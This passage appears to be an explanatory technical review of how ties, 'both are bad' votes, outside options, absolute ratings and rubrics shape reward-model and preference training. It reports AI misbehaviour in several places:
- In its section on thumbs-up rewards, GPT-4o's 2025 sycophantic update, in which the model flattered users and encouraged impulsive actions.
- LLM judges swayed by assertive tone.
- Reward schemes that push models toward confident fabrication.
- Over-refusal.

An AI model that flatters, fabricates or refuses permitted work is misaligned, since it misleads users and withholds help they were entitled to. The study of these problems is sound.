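*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that labelling ties at random also reduces the bias without removing it, because the original pairs still favour the unwanted feature. Its method instead labels every tie against the feature and weights the ties enough to cancel the original bias at the start of training.

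To stop a reward model from penalising hedges, a developer could pair each answer with a hedged copy and declare the two tied. This would at best make the scores neutral about hedging, much as Fein and colleagues' correction did. But a hedge should help only when the answer is wrong, so teaching the model when to reward one requires pairs with a winner, like those in PPO-M.

The method also depends on someone recognising which responses are equally good. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the work, asked what happens if the best available judgment is only a careful impression of quality. According to the reply, tie training can reduce reliance on whatever fools a hasty judge, but can't correct errors that a careful judge still makes.

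### Do reward models recognise equally good answers?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test called Ties, made up of 102 questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A good reward model should score every correct answer clearly above every incorrect one, without scoring one correct answer much higher than another.

The score depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 4 and 3.5 points, and the incorrect answer "brown" 1. It meets both conditions. If it gives them 6, 3 and 2, the order is still right, but the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown. A language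 model trained on those scores would gain more from switching from green to red than from correcting brown to green.

In the published results, the reward model with the best overall average, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 81.2 out of 100 on Ties. Two smaller models in the same series scored 67.4 and 67.7. Among general-purpose models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2. Two versions of LMUnit, a specialised judge, had the highest scores in that table, 90.1 and 90.6.

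Malik and colleagues also trained reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The best one built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.4 when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 on another and 87.6 on both. A large Llama model trained on both scored 88.3. The test has only 102 questions, so small differences mean little, but these results show that a reward model can learn to treat correct answers alike without a tie loss. If red beats brown as often as green does, red and green end up with close scores even if nobody compares red with green directly.

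The test covers only ties between correct answers that anyone can check. It doesn't show how a reward model handles two equally bad answers or a pair that raters couldn't judge.

### What Arena's draws reveal

Rating systems for chatbots usually treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally capable, so they move the models' ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on 106,000 Arena votes for text chat, 24,000 for search and 30,000 for images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

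They went through the votes in order, predicted each outcome from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. When they skipped the updates for draws, the predictions improved by about 1–3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the test still included draws. With a Bradley–Terry system on the search votes, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help, so the improvement didn't come simply from making fewer updates.

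The team had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity to find out what draws depend on. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They were less likely on the most subjective prompts, perhaps because people react more strongly to creative writing. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. On an easy question, such as the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one can both answer correctly, so the voter declares a draw even though the models differ in ability.

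This is a good reason to be careful with ties when ranking chatbots, but not to discard them when training reward models. A reward model scores individual responses, and the two answers about France are equally good. It is therefore right to move their scores closer together, even though it would be a mistake to do the same to the two chatbots' ratings.

The study explains only some of the draws. The rate of draws did not clearly differ between prompts of intermediate and high difficulty, but the draws could have had several causes. On a hard question, both models may have failed, or the voter may have been unable to tell which one was right.

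### "Equal", "I can't tell" and "these can't be compared"

Even a rater who isn't objecting to both responses may press "tie" either because they are equally good or because the rater can't tell which is better. Only the first is a reason to give the responses equal scores.

An example shows how much the difference matters for abstentions. Suppose half of the raters can check an answer. They prefer a correct answer to an abstention 90% of the time, and an abstention to a wrong answer 70% of the time. The other half can't check, and if forced to choose, they pick a plausible answer over an abstention 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The table compares forced choice with two ways of handling a "can't tell" button, assuming that every rater who can't check presses it.

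| Raters who can't check | Correct answer beats abstention | Abstention beats wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must pick a winner | 90% | 40% | Below zero |
| Press "can't tell", which counts as a tie | 70% | 60% | 32% |
| Press "can't tell", which training leaves out | 90% | 70% | 28% |

The model should always guess when raters are forced to choose, but when they have the button, it should abstain if its confidence is low. The confidence threshold is similar whether the developer counts button presses as ties or leaves them out. However, counting them as ties reduces the gap between a correct and a wrong answer from 3.04 points to 1.25, so training puts less weight on correctness relative to features that every rater can judge, such as a tidy layout. Leaving them out, as the 2017 experiments did, avoids this, though sending the pair to someone who can check it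 would be better still.

A "can't tell" button helps only if raters realise that they can't check an answer, so it won't catch errors they miss because the answer sounds confident. No study of language models described here has compared forced choices, ties and "can't tell" votes from the same human raters, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown.

A rater may also understand both responses and still be unable to rank them. For example, one response might refuse a request and explain why, while the other gives a cautious partial answer. The rater may think the refusal is safer and the partial answer more useful, but have no common measure for safety and usefulness. Slightly improving one response can distinguish this case from equality. Correcting a clumsy sentence in the refusal would make it the better response if the two were exactly equal, but the rater will probably still be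 unable to choose if they can't be compared.

A single score can't represent that, because giving the partial answer the same score as both the original refusal and the improved one would make the two refusals equal, although the improved one is better. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphDPO, which arranges several responses to a prompt in layers and trains only on the preferences between layers. Responses that can't be compared share a layer, so they aren't forced into an order and the missing comparison adds nothing to the loss. GraphDPO did better than existing methods on reasoning and programming tasks. But it also puts tied responses in a shared layer, so training doesn't directly draw their scores together the way a Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss would.

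## What happens when a rater thinks neither answer is acceptable?

A comparison form can record that a rater found both responses unacceptable, but not with a tie button alone. Several large projects add a separate button, with a label such as "both are bad" or "neither response is valid". The pipeline then usually scores the vote as a tie or deletes it.

### Where the votes go

Voters on Chatbot Arena who can't pick a winner can keep chatting until one emerges. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two more buttons for unsure voters, "tie" and "both are bad", but its ranking method has no separate value for "both are bad". Users in ehalit's forum thread *Human level representation?* quoted Arena's early rating code, which counted either vote as half a win for each model.

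Counting a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model pulls their ratings together. Under the Elo system that Arena used at the time, a model rated 200 points above its opponent is expected to average 0.76 wins per comparison, so it loses points if both models answer a hard question badly and it gets only half a win.

Arena probably still counts a "both are bad" vote as a tie, though its current documentation doesn't confirm this. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes feed a Bradley–Terry rating, as they do in the ranking code that the company published for its leaderboards when it was called LMArena. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists many changes of method since August 2025, but none to the scoring of "both are bad". Since May 2026, the rankings have also included comparisons that Arena inserts into ordinary one-model chats. Arena uses only the votes that name a winner from these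 comparisons, so they can't record a judgment that both answers are bad.

Arena uses a reward model called AutoEval to rank new chatbots before enough people have voted on them. In describing it, Arena acknowledges that ties are ambiguous and that training needs to model them explicitly. But AutoEval's votes depend only on the difference between two scores, so it votes the same way on two excellent responses as on two terrible ones if the gap is the same.

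Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a similar leaderboard without a plain tie button. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users choose the left response, the right response, "both good" or "both bad", so anyone who doesn't pick a winner has to say whether the responses are good or bad. The ranking accepts only 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, so "both good" and "both bad" apparently both become 0.5. After a tie, the chat continues with the response from the model the user was already talking to, so a user who rejects both responses still has one of them in the conversation.

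The same votes can be scored in other ways. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of one release of Arena votes, scores a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. This is closer to what the voter meant, but the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula can't use these scores because it requires one side's loss to be the other side's win.

A ranking doesn't show how often voters reject both answers, but a separate count of those votes does. In AI Engineer's talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Peter Gostev of Arena looked only at battles between the top 25 models. Voters rejected both responses in roughly 17–20% of these before reasoning models appeared, about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and about 9% in the latest period. On software questions from experts, the share fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. The prompts also changed over this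 period, and Gostev warns that harder requests can raise the rate even while models improve.

These figures are the rates at which voters reject both responses in a pair, not the failure rates of single models. If two models failed independently, a 9% rejection rate would mean that each fails 30% of the time, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they always failed on the same prompts, each would fail 9% of the time. Both models tend to fail on hard prompts, so the true rate is probably between 9% and 30%, or higher if some voters pick the less bad response instead of rejecting both.

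For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a six-point scale with no tie, or choose "Neither response is valid". If even one annotator chose that option, the team removed the whole sample, so the dataset does not include these judgments. The team had used the same rule for its earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference.

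A rule like this can remove a lot of data. If each annotator independently rejected 10% of pairs, the rule would delete 27% of samples with three annotators and 41% of those with five. Annotators probably tend to reject the same pairs, which would lower these figures. Prompts that models handle badly would still lose the largest share of samples, and those are the prompts where examples of failure are most useful for training a reward model.

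### An option with its own score

A user in ehalit's thread suggested counting "both are bad" as a loss for both answers against a hypothetical perfect AI, but a perfect AI would beat good answers too. A barely acceptable answer would be a better opponent, because a response that loses to it is not worth giving.

Rho and Lee build a reward model around a similar idea, which they adapt from the economist Daniel McFadden's work on how people choose. A shopper comparing two coats can also leave without buying either, and economists call this the outside option. In the same way, a rater can choose one of the responses or reject them all. If R_i is the score of response i, then

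P(choose i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ exp(R_j)),

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(R_j)),

where the sum runs over the responses on offer. The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), because the outside option always has a score of zero. This supplies the zero point that comparisons alone can't provide. A rater who sees a single response with a score of 0 is equally likely to accept or reject it. Rho and Lee treat any response that scores above zero as acceptable.

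Two pairs with the same gap show what the extra option adds.

| Scores | Better answer wins under Bradley–Terry | Rater chooses better answer | Rater chooses worse answer | Rater rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 73% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| −1 and −2 | 73% | 24% | 9% | 67% |

With the outside option, raters should accept one answer from the first pair almost every time and reject both answers in the second pair two-thirds of the time.

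Rejections also change what the reward model learns. Suppose the model scores two answers −1 and −2, and a rater finds both unacceptable. The table shows how far one training step would move each score, as a multiple of the step size, if the scores could move separately.

| What happens to the judgment | Push on the better answer | Push on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rater has to pick a winner and picks the better answer | +0.27 | −0.27 |
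| It counts as a tie | −0.23 | +0.23 |
| The developer deletes it | 0 | 0 |
| It counts as a choice of the outside option | −0.24 | −0.09 |

Only an outside option, which lets the rater reject both answers, lowers both scores. Counting the vote as a tie raises the score of the lower-scored answer, even though the rater wanted neither. Forcing a choice is even riskier with DPO. If both responses explain how to get into a neighbour's phone, training raises the probability of the explanation the rater picked.

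Deleting rejections does less damage than the table might suggest. Among votes that name a winner, the formula gives odds of exp(R_A − R_B) in favor of A, however often raters reject both answers. If the formula describes raters correctly, deleting only the rejections removes the zero but keeps the gaps between scores. This may partly explain how a reward model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference still reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of ranking. Wang and colleagues describe that score as about ten points above the previous best. But their rule also deletes the votes of annotators who named a winner on the same pair.

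If a developer discards some of the rejections, a score of zero no longer marks the borderline between acceptable and unacceptable. A developer might do this for balance, because rejections may greatly outnumber choices of any one response. Rho and Lee show that it shifts every score. Dropping half of the rejections at random, for example, raises all scores by ln 2, or 0.69. A response that raters accept only one time in three would then appear to be exactly on the borderline.

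The formula has a well-known weakness in economics: it assumes that the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose a response scores −2, so that a rater who sees it alone rejects it 88% of the time. If the rater sees ten near-copies of it, the formula predicts that they reject the whole set only 42% of the time, although ten copies of a bad answer are no better than one. The error is smaller with only two responses, and for two copies the predicted rejection rate is 79%. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable when all the responses answer one prompt, but note that similar options would need a richer model.

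### What the zero is good for

In theory, giving a reward model a meaningful zero doesn't make the language model it trains any more cautious, because subtracting each prompt's standard of acceptability only shifts all the scores for that prompt by a constant. In practice, the rejections might still help by giving the reward model more examples of bad responses.

A developer could make the zero matter in training by always giving "I don't know" a reward of 0. Answering would then earn more than abstaining only when the answer's expected score was positive. But raters' mistakes would still determine how confident the model needs to be before answering. If raters who see one answer at a time accept a correct one 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, the scores are 2.20 and −0.85, and the break-even confidence is 28%, as in the earlier example with comparisons. Rejecting an answer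 also doesn't mean preferring an abstention, because a rater may think that a made-up pet is unacceptable and find "I don't know" equally useless.

The zero is more useful when a system has to decide whether to show a response at all. In best-of-N, the system can return the winning candidate only if it scores above zero, and otherwise return nothing or pass the question to a person. But this check becomes too lenient as N grows. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores 10% of responses above zero on hard prompts, where nearly every response is bad. A single sample passes the check 10% of the time, but the best of 32 passes 97% of the time.

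Rho and Lee therefore raise the bar as the number of samples grows. They choose a threshold τ that satisfies

F(τ)^N = F(0),

where F(s) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score s or less. In the example, F(0) is 0.9, so with 32 samples the threshold has to exceed 99.7% of the scores. The best of 32 then passes only 10% of the time, like a single sample before. To save computing time, the system generates its candidates in batches and stops as soon as one clears the current threshold.

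### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method with Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They gave it the openings of negative reviews, and it wrote two continuations of each. A sentiment classifier, rather than human raters, scored how positive each continuation was on a scale from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counted as acceptable. To imitate a human choice, the researchers added random noise to the two scores and to the outside option's score of zero, then recorded whichever option came out highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated choices.

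The simulated raters were noisy enough that they would reject both continuations 16% of the time when both were perfect, and accept one 42% of the time when both were hopeless. It is encouraging that the reward model still learned a usable zero from their labels.

The doubling of best-of-N failures mentioned earlier was a rise from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. A failure here is an unacceptable response that the reward model scored above zero, so the increase means that more of the bad responses got past this check. It doesn't mean that users would see more bad reviews overall, and the average true quality of the responses improved.

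Splitting the 32 samples into two batches of 16 and using the higher thresholds cut these failures by 70%, to 63. The table shows how the check sorted the best candidates. Its counts total 2,000 for each method, although the text describes 1,000 test prompts.

| Best candidate | Check at zero: passed | Check at zero: failed | Higher thresholds: passed | Higher thresholds: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
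| Acceptable | 1,539 | 74 | 1,053 | 548 |
| Unacceptable | 210 | 177 | 63 | 336 |

The stricter check let through 147 fewer unacceptable responses but rejected 474 more acceptable ones, about three for every additional unacceptable one it stopped. That would suit a service that answers medical questions but not one that writes film reviews. Rejecting acceptable responses resembles over-refusal, except that the system writes the answer before withholding it.

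The experiment is better evidence for the higher thresholds than for the outside option. Both columns of results come from the same reward model, which had already learned from rejections, so the 70% reduction comes from raising the threshold. Rho and Lee did not compare it with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and a well-chosen cut-off, which might have done about as well on this task because the outside option's true score was zero for every prompt. The method's main advantage should be learning a different standard for each prompt, such as a high one for a question about medicine and a low one for a limerick, but a test with a single standard can't show that.

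The thresholds also depend on the reward model's scores. Rho and Lee generated 150 responses to each candidate prompt and identified a prompt as hard if the reward model scored very few of them above zero. If the reward model systematically overrated some kind of bad response, such as a confident fabrication, this method would not identify the prompts that produce it as hard. Developers would need human judgments of current models' answers to find out how often this happens.

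### Whose standard?

Raters can agree about which of two answers is better and still disagree about whether either is good enough. Suppose lenient raters accept an answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score of 1, and strict raters accept it 12% of the time, which corresponds to −2. With equal numbers of each, the overall acceptance rate is 43% and the score is −0.3, so the system withholds the answer. If two-thirds of the raters are lenient, the rate is 53% and the score is 0.1, so the system shows the same answer.

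Ordinary comparisons avoid much of this problem because a rater's general strictness affects both responses equally. With an outside option, developers have to decide whose standard counts, either by choosing the raters or by writing down what makes a response unacceptable. HelpSteer's rule in effect applies the strictest annotator's standard to each pair, but only to delete data.

Arena notes that users' idea of a good response also shifts as their expectations evolve, so an answer that satisfied voters in 2023 might get a "both are bad" vote today. A reward model trained on old rejections would then set its zero, the cutoff for an acceptable answer, too low.

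Even a reliable rejection gives little guidance on what the model should have written. If raters reject both a spaniel and a parrot as answers to the question about the name and breed of Shakespeare's first pet, the reward model learns to score both answers lower, but not whether the raters wanted a different animal, a hedge or an abstention.

It would help if the form also asked raters for reasons and better answers. Wang and colleagues had annotators justify each choice in one or two sentences, which could separate false answers from those merely in the wrong language. When raters reject most of a model's answers, Rho and Lee recommend fine-tuning the model on better examples before collecting more votes. Raters could write some of these examples themselves. If someone who rejects both pets also writes "No record of one survives", the developer gains two pairs in which an abstention is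 preferred to an invented answer, and ordinary Bradley–Terry training can use both.

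## Do absolute ratings express more than comparisons?

Raters can also judge one response at a time, with a score, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a label such as "safe". These absolute ratings let a rater mark two fabricated answers as equally bad, or mark "I don't know" as good without comparing it to another response. How much this helps depends on how training uses the ratings and what raters reward.

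### Scores on a fixed scale

The simplest method trains a reward model to predict the rating by minimising the squared error, (r(x, y) − rating)². Adding ten points to every score the model gives for a prompt would change this loss, so training determines the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them.

Few datasets allow a fair test of ratings against comparisons, because most contain only one kind of judgment. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) collected both for the same responses. Annotators rated two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. They then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better, with no option to declare a tie. The paper trained reward models on each kind of judgment, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on the first version of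 RewardBench. RewardBench's safety questions test whether a reward model scores refusing an unsafe request above complying with it.

| Training data | RewardBench overall | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 94.3 |

Ratings did better than plain comparisons, but most of the overall lead disappeared when the loss also used the strength of each preference:

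loss = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where m runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Another version, which required the winner to lead by m points, scored 94.6 on safety, the same as the ratings. Much of the apparent weakness of comparisons therefore came from discarding what annotators had recorded. The two kinds of judgment also complement each other. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

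A fixed scale is most useful when a system has to apply a cutoff. The ratings model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where 0 means "not helpful", 3 "mostly helpful" and 4 "perfectly helpful". A developer can discard every training example that the model scores below 3 and apply roughly the same standard to poetry and tax advice. The scores of the team's best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench and were meaningful only within a single prompt.

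Ratings can also express how much is at stake. Suppose a correct dose of medicine earns 4 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. The abstention then needs an average rating of 3.6. With votes, the same threshold required raters to prefer the abstention to the wrong dose by about 387 million to one. But hardly anyone would give "I don't know" a 3.6 if asked how helpful it is. If raters gave it 1, the model would score best by answering whenever it was more than 25% sure. The scale also stops at 0, so a rater can't mark a dangerous answer lower than a merely useless one.

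### Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed how to train a language model directly on good/bad labels. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Like DPO, KTO needs no separate reward model. It uses the log-ratio r = log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], which measures how much more probable training has made a response. The loss is

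λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a good response, and

λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a bad one.

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much the good and bad labels count, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point z₀ is the average log-ratio of the model's own responses, so it measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. If training makes all text resembling a good response more probable, z₀ rises too and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what makes that response good.

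Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling from the model throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the resulting log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero.

If a user gives a thumbs-down to two explanations of how to get into a neighbour's phone, KTO pushes both down, whereas DPO would have to push one of them up. KTO can also learn from a single thumbs-up for an abstention. However, only the label determines whether a response counts as good enough, because KTO's reference point isn't a standard of quality. It depends on how far the model has drifted and is the same for every example in the batch.

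KTO performed well with less information than DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback got 53.5% of school maths problems right with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. It still got 50.0% right when KTO used only one response from each pair. In another test, people compared the trained models' answers with reference answers from a dataset, making 214 comparisons for each method. They preferred KTO's answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%.

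These results don't show that absolute labels contain more information, because Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels from comparisons, marking every winner as good and every loser as bad. They call this assumption naive. If a rater had picked the less bad of two fabrications, KTO would have trained the model to produce it. The experiments show that training can work without pairs, but they didn't measure abstention or hedging. *MR-Align* (2025) built on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

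Pairwise comparisons stay the same if a constant is added to the score of every response to a prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that this constant affects how good a response appears relative to a fixed reference point, so we can't tell from comparisons alone whether people regard a response as a gain or a loss.

### A zero between safe and unsafe

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used labels to give a model of harm a meaningful zero. Their annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels trained a cost model C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Its loss is

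−log σ[C(y₁) − C(y₂)] − log σ[s₁C(y₁)] − log σ[s₂C(y₂)],

where y₁ is the more harmful response and y₂ the less harmful one, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. They amount to comparing each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary, much as Rho and Lee's outside option works for acceptability.

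Suppose the cost model assigns costs of −1 and −2 to two harmful explanations of how to get into a phone, wrongly treating both as safe. The comparison term alone would raise the first cost by 0.27 times the step size and lower the second by the same amount. With the labels included, the first would rise by 1.00 times the step size and the second by 0.61 times, so the model would learn that both are harmful.

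Reinforcement learning then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. The algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the helpfulness score, raising λ when the average cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The zero point of the cost scale matters, unlike in ordinary RLHF, because shifting all the costs would change their average and therefore λ. One weakness is that very safe responses can offset some harmful ones, because the limit applies to the average.

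Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. The team also collected new data and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses, so the zero doesn't explain all of the improvement. In a more direct test, they relabelled the first round's responses with one overall preference and trained on those labels in the usual way. Helpfulness improved, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged these separately.

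*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparison term forces one of two harmless responses to have a higher cost, and gives examples of safe responses that the earlier cost model marked unsafe. A higher cost need not be above zero, since costs of −2 and −3 would satisfy every term in the loss. But the objection is partly right early in training. If both responses start at −1, the comparison raises the cost of the supposedly worse one by 0.50 while its "harmless" label lowers it by only 0.27, so the response moves toward "unsafe". Once the gap between the two costs is wide enough, its cost falls instead. Letting annotators declare a tie would remove the upward push from the comparison.

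*Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains its cost model on labels alone. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the cost, it reduced harm much less than their model that combined labels with comparisons. Labels mark the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, but comparisons also help by showing which of two responses on the same side is worse.

### Ratings and comparisons often disagree

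If ratings and comparisons measured the same opinion, the higher-rated response would usually win the comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of responses. One group of crowdworkers rated each response separately from 1 to 7, while another group compared the two responses in each pair and could mark them as equal. GPT-3.5 Turbo both rated and compared the responses in 42,000 pairs.

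| Outcome | Humans | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings equal, comparison named a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings differed, comparison was a tie | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats therefore disagreed on almost 60% of pairs, mostly because one produced a winner and the other didn't. When both produced a winner, the human verdicts matched about two-thirds of the time. Overall agreement was still weak, since unrelated human judgments would have matched on 33% of pairs, given how often each format produced ties and wins.

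Part of the disagreement is probably ordinary noise between people. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators rated and compared the responses in one task, the difference in ratings correlated with the preference at 0.90. But seeing the responses together also seems to matter. Even when Bansal and colleagues collected ratings in both settings, the verdicts from side-by-side ratings disagreed with those from separate ratings 58% of the time.

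The evaluation format also affected which trained system looked better. The team trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared these picks with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained system won 45.1% of the time, the ratings-trained one 39.2%, and the language model without either reward model 33.9%. When people instead rated each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained system and 5.0 for the ratings-trained one. A test that uses only one format may therefore favour systems trained on that format.

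Raters also use the scale differently, and one rater's standards can drift over a long session, which helps explain the disagreements. Suppose a strict rater would give an honest abstention 2 and a fabrication 1, while a lenient rater would give them 4 and 3. Both prefer the abstention. But if the strict rater sees only the abstention and the lenient rater sees only the fabrication, the fabrication gets the higher score, 3 to 2. A direct comparison by either rater would avoid this mistake. Having the same person rate both responses, or averaging several people's ratings, reduces the problem.

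Ratings also bunch together. About 80% of the ratings in Bansal and colleagues' data were above the midpoint of 4, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave mostly fives and sixes. If a careful hedge and an unjustified guess both receive a 6, a model trained on those ratings learns no difference between them. Two responses that would tie in a comparison can receive equal ratings, but so can two responses that really differ.

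### Which format is easier to distract?

A confident tone can sway an LLM judge more when it compares two responses than when it scores each one alone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting the response that each judge had ranked lower in a pair. One rewrite made the response more assertive, "leaving no room for doubt", without changing its facts. Another made it wordier, and a third made it more flattering. Across four open models used as judges, the assertive rewrite reversed 35.5% of pairwise verdicts but only 9.0% of verdicts based on absolute scores. The other two rewrites had similar results.

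The team then tested judges on pairs of responses that followed formatting instructions equally well. When scoring absolutely, judges gave both responses the same score in 85–93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When comparing the responses directly, they declared a tie only 2–7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. Judges looking for differences seem to pick a winner based on tone.

Coarse scores could explain some of this stability, since a judge that gives nearly everything a 6 will rarely change its verdict, but they don't explain all of it. When one response broke the formatting instructions and the researchers made it more assertive, pairwise judges picked the right response much less often, especially if the assertive one broke only one or two of the three instructions. Absolute scores remained about as accurate as before.

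This is good evidence for having LLM judges score hedged and unhedged answers separately, at least when the judges can check the quality they are scoring. Formatting rules are easy to check, and Tripathi and colleagues did not test factual accuracy or human raters. The earlier evidence is less favourable. Hedges misled two LLM judges more when the judges assessed a single answer than when they compared answers, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers favoured assertive responses even when rating each one separately.

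Missed errors distort ratings much as they distort votes. Suppose raters give a correct answer 4, an abstention 1 and a wrong answer 0, but give a wrong answer 4 when they miss the error. If half of them miss it, a wrong answer averages 2, so the model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining, however unsure it is. This happens whenever more than a quarter of raters miss the error.

### When thumbs-up became a reward

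In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing its release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. Its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

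Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are absolute, so users could reject a response without choosing another. This didn't prevent sycophancy, because users can sincerely like being told they are right. Training a model on their approval can therefore discourage it from saying "I'm not sure that's a good idea" when that is warranted.

The case doesn't show that thumbs ratings are worse than comparisons. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. Users also seemed to like the new model in OpenAI's small trials, which normally track both side-by-side preferences and thumbs ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. OpenAI still says thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something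 went wrong.

### Do written rubrics give credit for doubt?

A rubric specifies which qualities a human or LLM judge should reward and how much each one matters, so it can correct for some instinctive preferences. It works with both absolute ratings and comparisons. For example, HelpSteer2-Preference instructed annotators comparing responses to prefer the one that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and to favour responses that challenge a false premise. It also instructed them to search the internet if they were unsure about correctness.

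This rewards a hedge about Shakespeare's lost years but not one about the boiling point of ethanol, which has a definite answer even if the model can't give it. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* rubric compares a response's confidence with its correctness, so it can also reward a model for expressing doubt about its own wrong answer.

Rubrics treat refusals just as unevenly. The published priorities in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines put following instructions first and correctness second, and don't mention justified refusals. Under Safe RLHF's 14-category checklist, by contrast, a bare refusal will normally pass as safe whether the request was dangerous or harmless, so developers need the separate helpfulness score to teach the model when to answer.

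A rubric that doesn't explicitly penalize abstaining can still reward guessing. For example, a rubric might give 6 points for the correct fact, 2 for a useful explanation and 2 for clear writing. A correct answer then scores 10, a fluent wrong answer 4, and a clear "I don't know" 2, so the model should always guess. If the rubric also deducts 6 points for a false claim, the wrong answer scores −2, and the model should guess only when it is more than 33% confident. Raising that threshold to 75% would take a deduction of 26 points.

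Unlike a five-point scale, a rubric can include a deduction that large, so a developer can choose the break-even confidence directly. But the judge applies the deduction only when it notices that the claim is false. If the judge misses half of the false claims, the 26-point deduction averages 13, and the break-even confidence falls from 75% to 58%.

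## Do rewards for abstaining make models more honest?

Deducting points for false claims is easiest on factual questions with known answers. Developers don't need raters or reward models for these questions, because a program, or an LLM judge with a reference answer, can check each response. Reinforcement learning then uses the result as the reward. Usually, a correct answer earns one point and any other response, including an abstention, earns zero.

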